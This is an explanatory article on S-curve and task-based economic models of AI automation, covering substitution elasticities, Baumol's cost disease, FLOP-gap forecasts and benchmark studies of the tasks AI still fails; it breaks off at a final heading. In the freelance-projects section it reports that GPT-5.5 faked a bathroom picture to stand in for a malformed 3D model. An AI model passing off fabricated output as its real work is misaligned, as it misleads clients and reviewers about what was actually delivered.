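# S-curve models of task automation by AI, and whether the last hard tasks delay the economic effects

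## What does it mean to say that a share of tasks is automated?

Task-based economic models describe production as a long list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Economists built them to study automation in general and now apply them to artificial intelligence. The central number in these models is the share of tasks automated, which is the fraction of all tasks, between 0 and 1, that machines do without human labour. In many of the models this share follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. That leaves a tail of hard or unusual tasks that people still do after machines have taken over most others. Some economists expect this tail to hold growth down for decades, while others expect growth to become very fast even while people still have work to do. Much of the disagreement is about what the share counts and how tasks combine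 in production.

### From jobs to tasks

A job is a bundle of tasks. Radiologists, for example, do more than read scans, so software that reads scans well takes over only part of their job (Charles Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). Many studies of AI start from the O*NET database, which lists the tasks of around 800 US occupations. But employers partly decide where one task ends and the next begins. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of small steps that firms group into tasks and then into jobs, weighing the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordination. A firm that regroups these steps can change the number of tasks, so any "share of tasks" depends on how the tasks are listed.

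Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) gave the task view its standard form. In his model, an innovation reduces the labour that production needs but increases the capital it needs. Producers therefore adopt it only in countries with high productivity, where wages are high enough to make it profitable. Later models keep this logic. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a task is automated once ψK/r is at least as large as ψL/w, where ψK and ψL are the amounts of the task that one unit of capital and one unit of labour can produce, r is the cost of capital, and w is the wage.

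Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and handles ten invoices an hour, so each invoice costs $3. If software can handle them for $2 each, the employer will automate the task. In a country where the same clerk earns $10 an hour, each invoice costs $1 by hand, so the employer will keep the clerk even though the software is just as capable. A task can therefore become automated because machines improve, machines get cheaper or wages rise, and the machine has to beat the worker only on cost.

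Jones and Tonetti prove that if the change is gradual, firms switch when machines can do the task for the same cost as people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines now doing the task improve faster than people do.

The automated share also depends on whether the list of tasks can grow, and economists differ on this. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in a 2018 model that much later work builds on, let research invent new tasks as well as automate old ones. If new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones, the share stays constant even as automation continues. Jones and Tonetti hold the list fixed. In their farm example, "till the soil" remains one task whether people do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor. They also assume that no task ever goes back from machines to people, so the share can only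 rise.

### Capability, deployment and cost share

A claim that "80 per cent of tasks" are automated can refer to capability (the tasks a machine can do), deployment (the tasks people use it for), or cost share (the fraction of total spending that goes to the automated tasks). These figures can differ widely.

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared capability with deployment task by task. It measured capability using ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could make a task at least twice as fast. It measured deployment by counting the tasks that appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude, with full weight where Claude did the task itself and half weight where it assisted a person. In computer and mathematical occupations, the capability figure was 94 per cent and the deployment figure was 33 per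 cent. For example, authorising drug refills counts as fully feasible, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal restrictions, missing software links and the need for a human check can all limit the use of AI on feasible tasks.

"Twice as fast" is a much weaker test than "without human labour", which raises the capability figure, but the ratings are based on language models of early 2023, which lowers it. The deployment figure covers only one company's products. The size of the gap between the two figures is therefore very uncertain, but the errors would have to be enormous to close it.

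Cost share is the quantity people most often leave out. Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks automated in the American private business sector and compared it with the share of income that goes to capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. In their model, capital's share of income is the cost share of the automated tasks.

| Year | Share of tasks automated | Capital's share of income |
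|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

By 2023 machines did about four-fifths of the tasks and accounted for about two-fifths of the income. The income figures come from government statistics. The task figures are much less reliable, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each one was automated in each decade, counting every task equally. They call this their "heroic measurement" and warn that the numbers may change. But even if the 2023 task figure were off by twenty points, the pattern would be much the same, with the share of tasks automated rising steeply over half a century while the share of income spent on them hardly changed.

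Computers are a clearer example, and the evidence doesn't depend on a chatbot's judgement. The share of American business income paid to computers peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though the amount of computing power in use has grown enormously.

### Tasks that replace each other and tasks that need each other

To see how a flood of something can lower its share of spending, take two small firms with two tasks each.

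In the first firm, staff at two desks answer the same kind of customer question, ten a day at each desk. Software then takes over one desk and answers 1,000 a day. The firm now answers 1,010 questions a day, and the slower desk has little effect on the total.

The second firm is a clinic where each patient needs one scan read and one consultation. Each day it can read ten scans and hold ten consultations, so it treats ten patients. Software raises the number of scans it can read to 1,000. The clinic still treats ten patients a day, and its capacity to read the other 990 scans goes unused.

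The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures where a pair of tasks lies between these extremes. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities when their relative price changes by one per cent. σ is infinite for the two desks, since either desk will do, and zero for the clinic. The table below uses the standard formula with a constant σ and equal weights on the two tasks. Before the machine arrives, output and the quantity of each task are all 10.

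| σ | Output when one task rises from 10 to 1,000 | Output when that task rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (either task will do) | 505 | No limit |
| 1 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 | 10 |

If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of the other. Below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves total output finite. Economists call essential tasks in short supply "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones writes that making seventeen of twenty links infinitely strong can have modest effects.

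The table leaves out what happens to workers freed by automation. If the person who used to read scans at the clinic can hold consultations instead, the clinic treats twenty patients rather than ten. Automating one essential task therefore helps even when σ is zero, because workers can move to the tasks that remain. How much it helps depends on whether the freed workers can do those tasks.

These models distinguish between substitution within a task and substitution between tasks. Within a single task, a machine can replace a person completely, so a scan read by a machine is worth the same as one read by a radiologist. Tasks are poor substitutes for each other, because no number of scans makes up for a missing consultation. A clinic that automates all its scan reading can therefore still have too few doctors for consultations.

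The elasticity also determines how spending is divided between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and the relative price of a task falls by 10 per cent, its relative quantity rises by only about 5 per cent, so spending on it falls by about 5 per cent relative to spending on the other task. If σ were above 1, the quantity would rise by a larger percentage than the price fell, and the task's share of spending would grow. Jones and Tonetti take the falling income share of computers as evidence that the elasticity is below 1.

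### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol described the same shift in spending decades before anyone connected it with AI. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into two sectors. In one, such as manufacturing, output per hour of labour grows at a steady rate. In the other, it stays constant because the labour is itself what the customer pays for. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would object to a performance that used less.

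Wages rise in both sectors because workers can move between them. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* gives the example of a string quartet that has to raise pay to keep its cellist from leaving for a better-paid job. If wages and factory productivity both grow by 2 per cent a year, the cost of a factory good stays flat while the cost of a concert rises by 2 per cent every year. Economists use the term Baumol's cost disease for the way things that improve slowly become more expensive relative to things that improve fast.

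If buyers can do without the more expensive product, it becomes a luxury or disappears; Baumol's examples include hand-made pottery and the great country house with its staff. If they keep buying both products in the same proportions, workers have to move steadily into the stagnant sector, and growth slows. With a constant labour force, Baumol's formula for the growth rate is r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is the productivity growth of the fast sector, t is time in years and K is the starting ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the fast one. If r is 2 per cent and each sector starts with half the workers, growth begins at 1 per cent a year and falls to about 0.5 per cent after fifty years and about 0.2 per cent after a hundred. By then the stagnant sector employs 88 per cent of all workers, although productivity in the fast sector is still rising by 2 per cent a year.

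*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applied this argument to AI. They sort tasks, whereas Baumol sorted industries. Capital, which accumulates, does the automated tasks, and a fixed supply of labour does the rest. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their leading example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the share of tasks automated approaches 100 per cent. Capital's share of income nevertheless levels off at around one-third, and labour keeps the other two-thirds while doing a share of tasks that shrinks towards zero.

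That outcome is only a possibility. Aghion and colleagues describe two opposing effects. Each newly automated task increases spending on machines, while the falling price of what machines already make reduces it. Which effect is larger depends on how automation proceeds, and they concede that economists do not know enough to say which assumptions are right.

### The question about the last tasks

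Suppose machines do 90 or 95 per cent of all tasks, at ever lower cost. Does the economy already have most of the benefit of full automation, or does most of it come only when the remaining tasks are automated?

"Benefit" can mean a higher level of output or a faster rate of growth, and whether the last hard tasks delay it can depend on which is meant. Jones and Tonetti work through a case in which machines do 95 per cent of tasks with unlimited productivity and people do the other 5 per cent for ever. They suggest that some tasks are likely to stay human for decades at least, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. In this case output rises considerably but stays finite, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones concludes more generally that growth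 speeds up only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Working out how large that majority must be, and whether 95 per cent is enough, requires numbers.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work, a difference that a single share of automated tasks does not show. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the quantity of that work also grows or the value of an extra unit becomes infinite. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the quantity of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests that energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and design may be supplementary. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power,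 and that total computing power will grow without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may permanently keep some of the supplementary work, which does not hinder growth.

Whether the last tasks persist and whether they delay growth are separate questions, and evidence on one doesn't settle the other. A horn quintet still needs five players, but that isn't considered a cause of slow growth. A task can also delay growth only temporarily. If every new drug has to pass through a laboratory step that only people can perform, that step limits the supply of new drugs until a machine can perform it. The last tasks can delay growth for decades only if people must keep doing them for decades and the rest of the economy cannot grow without them.

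## Why would automation follow an S-curve?

People must keep doing the last tasks for longer if those tasks are much harder for machines than the ones before them. Most models of AI automation build a curve from this idea by giving each task a requirement, the level of capability at which a machine can do it. Capability rises over time, and the share of tasks automated is the fraction whose requirement it has reached.

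Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of the sea rising over a landscape of human skills, such as arithmetic, chess, driving and science. Machines can do whatever is under water. How fast the land disappears depends on how fast the sea rises and how much land lies at each height.

Modellers usually measure AI capability in effective compute, which is the computation used for AI, adjusted upward as algorithms become more efficient. Because effective compute grows exponentially, they put it on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one step. If it grows tenfold every two years, capability rises one step in that time.

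Now suppose there are 100 tasks, with requirements spread over seven successive steps that hold 2, 9, 23, 32, 23, 9 and 2 tasks. As capability climbs these steps, the share of tasks automated rises from 2 per cent to 11, 34, 66, 89, 98 and then 100 per cent. This is an S-curve, even though capability climbs at a constant pace. The start and finish are slow only because few tasks have very low or very high requirements. If every step held the same number of tasks, the share would rise in a straight line to 100 per cent.

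The S-shape depends on task requirements clustering around a middle value. One reason to expect this is that a task's difficulty is the sum of many separate demands, such as memory, precision and judgement, and sums of many independent quantities tend to cluster in the middle. But this general statistical argument is weak evidence about the far end of the curve, where the last tasks are.

### The logistic curve in numbers

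The usual choice of S-curve is the logistic. Thomas Kwa uses it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It covers only the tasks involved in developing AI. The share of tasks automated is

f = 1/(1 + e^(−v(x − m)))

where x is the natural logarithm of effective compute, m is the value of x at which machines can do half the tasks, and v sets how steep the curve is.

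The formula is easier to read as the ratio of automated tasks to remaining tasks, f/(1 − f), which equals e^(v(x − m)). Each fixed increase in x multiplies this ratio by a fixed factor. The ratio is 1 when 50 per cent of tasks are automated, 9 at 90 per cent, 99 at 99 per cent and 999 at 99.9 per cent, so each of these steps multiplies it by between 9 and 11. If capability rises steadily, each step therefore takes about the same time.

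Kwa's assumptions imply a rough timeline. He guesses that going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute; this example uses 20 times. He assumes that software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 13 every year. If those rates continued, the share of tasks automated would go from 50 to 90 per cent in 2.6 years, from 90 to 99 in another 2.8, and from 99 to 99.9 in another 2.7. Late in the process, machines would take over about 57 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. This percentage is the automation rate used in many economic models. Aghion and colleagues also assumed a constant automation rate in their leading example.

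METR gives two reasons for using a logistic curve. It is the simplest curve that turns any level of capability into a fraction between 0 and 1, and it matches the intuition that, past the halfway point, each unit of progress automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. Neither reason comes from data on tasks. Kwa wanted to test the model on earlier years but thought this was probably infeasible because AI automated very little of its own development before 2025. The roughly equal waits are therefore an assumption about the curve's tail, and other S-curves give very different waits.

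### Thin tails, thick tails and ceilings

The table compares four possible distributions of task requirements. In each case capability rises steadily, and the scale is set so that the share of tasks automated takes ten years to rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

| Distribution of requirements | From 90% to 99% | From 99% to 99.9% | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread up to a ceiling | 2.3 years | 0.2 years | 2.5 years after 90% |
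| Normal (thin tail) | 8.2 years | 6.0 years | Never quite |
| Logistic | 10.9 years | 10.5 years | Never quite |
| Pareto (thick tail) | 14.3 years | 14.3 years | Never quite |

If task difficulty has a maximum, automation is complete once AI capability reaches it. A normal distribution (a bell curve) has no maximum, but very hard tasks are so rare that each tenfold cut in the share of tasks remaining takes less time than the one before.

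A Pareto distribution has many more extreme cases. Each tenfold increase in effective compute shrinks the share of tasks still out of reach by the same factor. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every year. If each tenfold increase halves the remaining share, raising the share of tasks within reach from 90 to 99 per cent takes 3.3 years. If it removes only a fifth of what remains, the same stage takes 10.3 years.

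The normal and logistic rows describe requirements on the logarithmic scale, while the Pareto row describes them in effective compute itself. Despite this difference in scale, the logistic curve behaves just like a Pareto distribution far out in the tail, so anyone who draws a logistic S-curve against the logarithm of compute has already assumed a thick tail of very demanding tasks. The Pareto case differs mainly in the early part of the path, because it has no slow start. The share rises fastest at the beginning and slows from then on.

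The tail could be even thicker. If the share of tasks not yet automated fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, and reached 10 per cent after ten years, it would not reach 1 per cent until year 100.

Measurements from the middle of the curve do little to show which case is right. Five years after the halfway point, the four curves in the table are at 70, 74, 75 and 78 per cent, and any realistic measurement of the share of tasks automated would have an error larger than those gaps. All four curves are constructed to reach 90 per cent at the same time, but one reaches full automation two and a half years later and the others never do.

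### The curves that modellers use

Much therefore depends on whether task complexity has a ceiling. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, analyze both cases, mainly to study wages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can do. In their model, machines can do every task whose complexity is below an "automation index", which grows exponentially. They prefer to measure a task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs to do it.

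In the unbounded case, some tasks always remain beyond the index. The "business-as-usual" scenario combines a Pareto distribution with exponential growth of the index, so machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period and never finish. In the bounded case, there is a most complex human task, and full automation arrives on a definite date. The argument for a bound is that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so nothing people do can require unlimited computation.

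That argument shows that a ceiling exists for tasks that depend only on thinking, but not that the ceiling is near. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within five years and within twenty, but these timelines are assumptions, chosen to span an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They also suggest that the unbounded case could represent a society that chooses to keep some work human, such as parts of what judges and priests do. More computation would not lead to that work being automated sooner. In another scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of harder tasks, which is closest to the situation that worries economists who expect a long delay.

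Davidson describes the distance to the ceiling with a single number, the FLOP gap. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a basic step of computer arithmetic. The gap is the difference in effective compute, counted in powers of ten, between AI that can readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can readily perform all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. Cognitive tasks include the thinking involved in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020.

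His best guess for the gap is four powers of ten, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. In his central case, AI can do 20 per cent of tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and 100 per cent at 10^36. He estimates that investment without any help from AI would raise effective compute by about half a power of ten a year. At that rate, crossing the gap would take about eight years, and a gap of eight powers of ten would take about sixteen.

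Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for a gap of four powers of ten is indirect. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five powers of ten. Extrapolations of language-model scores suggest that some benchmarks will require about four powers of ten more training computation than others. Comparisons between brain size and intelligence in people and chimpanzees suggest a gap of only about two powers of ten. The gap would exceed five if some work requires training on tasks that last months, while other work requires training only on tasks that last seconds.

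A reviewer of Davidson's work objected to the way he combined these figures. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, progress within one domain, such as from weak to strong play at the board game Go, is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks in the whole economy. The reviewer thought that several of the estimates were lower bounds, so Davidson should have relied on the largest instead of averaging them. The gaps could also add up. If language tasks span four powers of ten, and tasks that AI must learn by trial and error need another four, the total is eight. The objection is strong because the gap is meant to measure the variety of work in an economy, and most of the evidence comes from much narrower comparisons.

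Davidson interpolates between 20 and 100 per cent automation, as he explains in a summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. In the central case, the model's code puts 50 per cent automation at about 10^33.7 effective FLOP. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore automates about 17 percentage points of tasks between 20 and 50 per cent, and about 22 points between 50 and 100. Plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, automation speeds up until it reaches 100 per cent, so the curve has no slow tail and is not an S.

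*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* adds a tail to this model and measures the time from when the world economy begins to grow by more than 10 per cent a year until full automation. Without a tail, this takes five years. If a tenth of tasks lie in a tail that stretches over three, six or nine further powers of ten, it takes six, nine or fifteen years. If half of all tasks lie in the tail, it takes nine, sixteen or forty-one years. In this model, the wait is long only if the tail is both very demanding and large. These times are short partly because automated research speeds up AI progress in the model, so they would be longer if that effect were weak.

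*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, uses an even simpler curve. The share of tasks automated stays at its starting value until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute until it levels off at 100 per cent. The FLOP gap sets the length of the sloping part. If the starting share is 10 per cent and the gap is four powers of ten, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 22.5 per cent of tasks. Going from 99 to 100 per cent then takes only 11 per cent more effective compute.

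This is a ramp with two corners, and the last task is no harder to reach, relative to the one before it, than any other. Epoch AI chose the ramp because it is easy to work with, and the model can accept other curves. The model also assumes, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* states, that every task eventually becomes automatable with enough computation and innovation. A simulation that uses the standard ramp cannot provide evidence against a long tail of hard tasks, because the ramp excludes one by assumption.

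The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the share of coding tasks automated as a true logistic curve, but with an upper limit above 100 per cent. The forecasters consider a limit of exactly 100 per cent unrealistic because people would then always do some important coding tasks better than AI. The default limit is 105 per cent, which METR calls somewhat arbitrary.

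The extra five points have a large effect because they make the curve reach 100 per cent at the level of capability where an ordinary logistic curve with the same midpoint and steepness would be at about 95 per cent. Automation therefore finishes at a definite point instead of approaching completion indefinitely. Kwa keeps the limit at 100 per cent and describes this as a deliberately conservative choice. The two models give similar results for most of the path but differ on whether the last 5 per cent of tasks takes a long time.

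### One scale, one list, steady progress

All of these curves place tasks on a single scale of difficulty. The scale can be based on what is hard for machines rather than people, with arithmetic near the bottom and vision much higher. A single scale works poorly, however, when progress in one kind of work brings little progress in another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes such a case in software engineering, where AI does much better on large tasks whose results are easy to check. The AI Futures Project itself increasingly doubts that training computation works as a single number that determines capability.

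With two scales, the total can look quite different from a single S-curve. Suppose 80 per cent of tasks depend mostly on reasoning and 20 per cent on skilled hands, and machines reach the second group fifteen years after the first. The share of tasks automated climbs to about 80 per cent, stays there for years and then climbs again. During the pause, an economist who fitted a single curve to the data might wrongly conclude that the ceiling was 80 per cent, or that the remaining tasks formed a very long tail. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* points out that researchers have yet to find strong, regular gains from extra computation in robotics, so robotics could plausibly belong to the second group.

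The list of tasks may also grow. Suppose machines take over 20 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, while new tasks that only people can do add 2 per cent to the list. The share of tasks automated then settles at about 91 per cent, even though automation continues. *GATE* leaves out new tasks, which Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations.

Korinek and Suh defend the fixed list of tasks by dividing work into much smaller "atomistic" tasks, which in their view innovation recombines. Writing prompts for an AI system is new to job descriptions, but it consists of old activities such as deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it. This is reasonable as theory, but surveys and databases such as O*NET list the larger tasks, so the share of atomistic tasks automated is very hard to measure, and forecasts of it can't be checked directly against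 a count of O*NET tasks.

Weighting tasks by earnings causes a related problem, because a task's share of spending tends to fall when machines make it cheap. A list weighted by 2020 earnings therefore gives little weight to work that software had already made cheap by then. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* gives machine translation as a possible example and suggests repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010, which would change the share of the economy that the same machines appear to have automated.

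The length of the wait depends most directly on the assumption that progress is steady. In the logistic example above, going from 90 to 99 per cent requires about 1,300 times as much effective compute. This takes 2.8 years if effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, a little over ten years if it doubles every year, and thirty-two years if it grows by 25 per cent a year. The slower rates are plausible for computing power, one of the two ingredients of effective compute. METR assumes that its growth falls from a doubling every year in 2030 to 25 per cent a year by 2058, although better software would make effective compute grow faster than that.

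Progress could also come in jumps. The reviewer of Davidson's work would not have been shocked if a new prompting method or design had carried AI rapidly past all the remaining tasks. Davidson's framework can represent such a jump only as a very small FLOP gap. The same tail of hard tasks can take decades to be automated at one rate of progress and a few years at another. Forecasting a date requires estimates of both the distribution of task requirements and the future rate of progress, and an error in either moves the date.

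### The adoption curve

Economists and historians also use S-curves to describe how a technology spreads. These curves show adoption, for example the share of households with a telephone or the share of firms with a particular kind of software. A few enthusiasts start, most others follow once the product is cheaper and more familiar, and the last holdouts adopt it late or never. A technology can spread this way even if it does not improve.

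The automation curve counts the tasks that machines can do, and the curve for deployment, which counts the tasks they do in practice, can differ from it in timing and shape. If every task takes ten years to go from feasible to common practice, the deployment curve has the same shape as the capability curve but runs ten years later. If easy tasks take twenty years to spread and hard ones take five, perhaps because more capable AI is easier to install, deployment starts late and then rises more steeply than capability did. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* allows for this case and for the opposite one, in which regulation and safety concerns spread the economic effects of a sudden advance over many decades.

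Davidson's model leaves out most such delays. His definition of "readily" allows for up to a year of adjustment, and he treats practical difficulties with automating parts of jobs as a reason to use a smaller FLOP gap. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer doubted that this always works. Such delays and a smaller gap both shorten the time from 20 to 100 per cent, but the path could be very different. For AI research to speed up without limit, for example, the delay between inventing a method and using it has to shrink towards zero. The reviewer asked Davidson either to argue for that assumption or to model the delays directly.

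Adoption figures are therefore weak evidence about the last hard tasks. If the share of firms using AI levels off, the remaining firms may have no suitable work for it, may be waiting for a lower price, or may need something that no machine can yet do. Only the last case would mean that adoption is limited by the hard tasks at the end of the capability curve, and identifying that case requires testing AI on the tasks themselves.

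## How long is the tail of tasks that AI still fails?

Several research groups now measure the tail by giving AI systems many tasks and recording which ones they fail. The groups all find that AI is improving quickly, but their results differ on whether long tasks are much harder for it than short ones.

### Six thousand text tasks

The broadest test comes from MIT's FutureTech research group. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) began with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 on which a language model could save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information a worker would need. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

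Forty-one language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 produced the answers, and five models attempted each example. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60 per cent of answers reached that level, about 50 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better.

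To see how success depends on the length of a task, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + β log₁₀ T)))

Here p is the probability of an acceptable answer, T is the time a person would need, α sets the height of the curve and β sets its slope. They estimated β at −0.27, so the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) are about a quarter lower for a task that takes ten times as long. On the fitted curve, success falls only from about 68 per cent for ten-minute tasks to about 55 per cent for seventeen-hour tasks. In half of the 22 job families, the data showed no clear relationship between success and task length.

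Newer models did better on both short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of the best models on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60 per cent to over 70 per cent. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", as opposed to a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them.

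If progress continues at the same pace, projected success rates for 2030 are 88 to 97 per cent, depending on task length. For work as good as an average employee's, the range is 85 to 96 per cent, with near-perfect results by about 2035.

### Why the projection is an S-curve

The projection comes from adding the model's release date to the formula:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + δR + β log₁₀ T)))

R is the release date and δ is the yearly rate of improvement. As with the logistic curve in METR's forecast, steady progress multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor each year, here e^δ, or roughly 1.5 on the published estimates. A success rate of 60 per cent rises to 69 per cent after one year, 77 after two, 84 after three, 88 after four, 92 after five and 94 after six. The success rate p grows by δp(1 − p) per year, which is largest when p is 50 per cent and shrinks towards zero at either end,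 so p follows a sigmoid path.

The projected slow finish comes from the formula, because the data contain almost nothing from that part of the curve. Most of the observed tasks had success rates between 44 and 67 per cent, where a logistic curve is nearly straight. Mertens and colleagues tried a different formula and got similar projections, but that formula also approaches 100 per cent gradually. Small changes in the assumed rate of progress can move the date of near-complete success by years. If the success rate starts at 70 per cent in late 2025 and its odds grow 1.5-fold a year, it reaches 99 per cent in about 2035. If the failure rate instead halves every 2.5 years, success reaches 99 per cent in about 2038. Neither calculation allows for a group of tasks on which progress stops.

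Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. But the newest models in their data are from August 2025, and later measurements of software work show no slowdown.

### Why METR finds a steeper curve

METR measures an AI system by its "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system is expected to complete on half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs each AI system six times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results.

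By May 2026 METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, using a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

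Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's original data and got −1.08, four times as steep as their own slope. The table shows what each slope implies for a model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Success with slope −0.27 | Success with slope −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 57% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 43% | 25% |
| 200 hours | 37% | 10% |

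The slope also affects how suddenly AI's success rate rises. If the length of task that AI can manage grows tenfold a year, which is a doubling time of 3.6 months, then with a slope of −1.08 the success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about four years. At the pace in the MIT data, the same rise takes about eleven years. Mertens and colleagues put little weight on their own doubling time of 2.7 months, which suggests even faster progress than METR's, because when the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success at every length greatly increases the task length at which AI succeeds half the time.

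They considered several explanations for the difference in slope. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, which AI almost never fails, but leaving out the shortest tasks changes METR's slope only to −0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of how long a task takes would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Averaging across many models could also flatten the curve, but nearly all the curves for individual models are also much flatter than METR's.

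They consider the kind of work a more important explanation. In a long programming task, each step often depends on the one before, so a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. A long report may contain many separate points, and a manager may accept it even if one of them is weak. In their mathematical model, the curve is steeper when the number of dependent steps grows quickly with the length of the task.

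The design of the MIT study may also have made long tasks too easy. A tenth of the ratings are for tasks that workers said would take 25 hours or more, yet each brief fits in 150 words and each answer in 700. Much of a worker's time on such a task probably goes into finding information that the brief already supplies. If so, the test removed more of the difficulty from long tasks than from short ones.

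### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids that problem by using complete freelance projects with their original files. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed it with the company Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

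The best rate was 2.5 per cent when the index appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent less than eight months later. The failures include a ring design with crudely rounded prongs. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show the project's 3D model, which was malformed.

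Success on these projects does not fall with length either. AI still fails at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but it takes only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. This is only weak evidence for the flat MIT curve, because a model that already fails five projects out of six cannot do much worse on longer ones. It is also a reason for caution about the single scale of difficulty behind most S-curves, because outside software, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its place on that scale.

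The odds of success on freelance projects rose about sevenfold in under eight months, compared with roughly 1.5-fold a year on the MIT study's tasks. If the odds kept rising at that pace, the automation rate would pass 90 per cent before the end of 2027. But this projection extrapolates from two points, and the later models had better tools and an AI critic that sent work back for revision. It also assumes that music transcription and playtesting will be as easy to automate as the projects AI can already complete.

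### Tasks that AI always fails and tasks that it sometimes fails

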